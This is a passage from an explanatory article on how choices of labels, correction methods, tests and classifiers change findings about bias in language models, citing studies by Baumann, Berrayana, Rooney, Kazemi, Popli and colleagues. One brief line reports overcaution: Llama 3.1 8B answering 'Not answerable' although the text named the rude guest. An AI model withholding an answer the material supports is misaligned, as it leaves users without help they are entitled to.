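Human labels helped most. Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut the rate of false differences to about 10%, and using 1,000 cut the overall risk to about 20%. Correction methods, including design-based supervised learning, also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels.

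Baumann and colleagues conclude that human labels alone work better on average than any correction, whereas the June benchmark favoured the corrections. But the benchmark measured how far an estimate was from the reference, while Baumann and colleagues checked only whether it was significant and in the right direction. The corrections may also suit some collections better than others, as the benchmark's misinformation results suggest. The models in both studies are now old, and stronger ones should make fewer errors, but unequal error rates can still distort any model's estimates.

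Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried. This prevents people from picking the combination that gives the result they want, but it doesn't correct for a classifier that flags text more readily for one group.

### Other ways of measuring the same bias

Conclusions can also depend on the kind of test. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five language models for bias in three ways: by their answers to multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes, by another model's ratings of their replies to loaded questions, and by whether the sentiment of their text changed with the group mentioned. They used the same list of nationalities for all three.

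The rankings differed widely between tests. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice questions, second in the ratings and third on sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first in the ratings and last on sentiment. The rankings differed partly because the tests measure different things. Llama lost marks on the multiple-choice test for answering "Not answerable" when asked who was a rude guest, although the text said that a British friend had been rude. That answer may show excessive caution more than prejudice.

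The ratings also had problems. The rating model gave 7 out of 10, high enough to count as unbiased, to Flan-T5-XL's answer to why men are obsessed with sports, which was "They are competitive". A Llama model's longer answer about social and historical factors got 5 and counted as biased. The rating model, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models being ranked. With so few models and no margins of error, some of the changes in rank may be due to chance, but a ranking from any one of these tests is clearly weak evidence about bias in general.

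An easier check is to repeat the same test with a different classifier. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked eight models who usually does various jobs and household tasks, then had them write scripts about someone doing each one. GPT-4o-mini scored both the direct answers and the scripts on a scale from −2 for men to 2 for women, and the scripts were 0.72 points more male.

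The researchers rescored the direct answers with three other classifiers. The difference became −0.58 with Llama 3.1 8B, −0.51 with a program that matched fixed phrases, and −0.42 with Qwen 3 32B. It stayed statistically significant each time but shrank by up to 42%, even though each classifier agreed with GPT-4o-mini on the direction of at least 96.8% of the answers they both scored. This checked only half of the comparison, because GPT-4o-mini still identified the gender of every main character in the scripts. The researchers checked those labels against human annotators, and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in 69 of the 71 sampled scripts where two annotators named the same gender.
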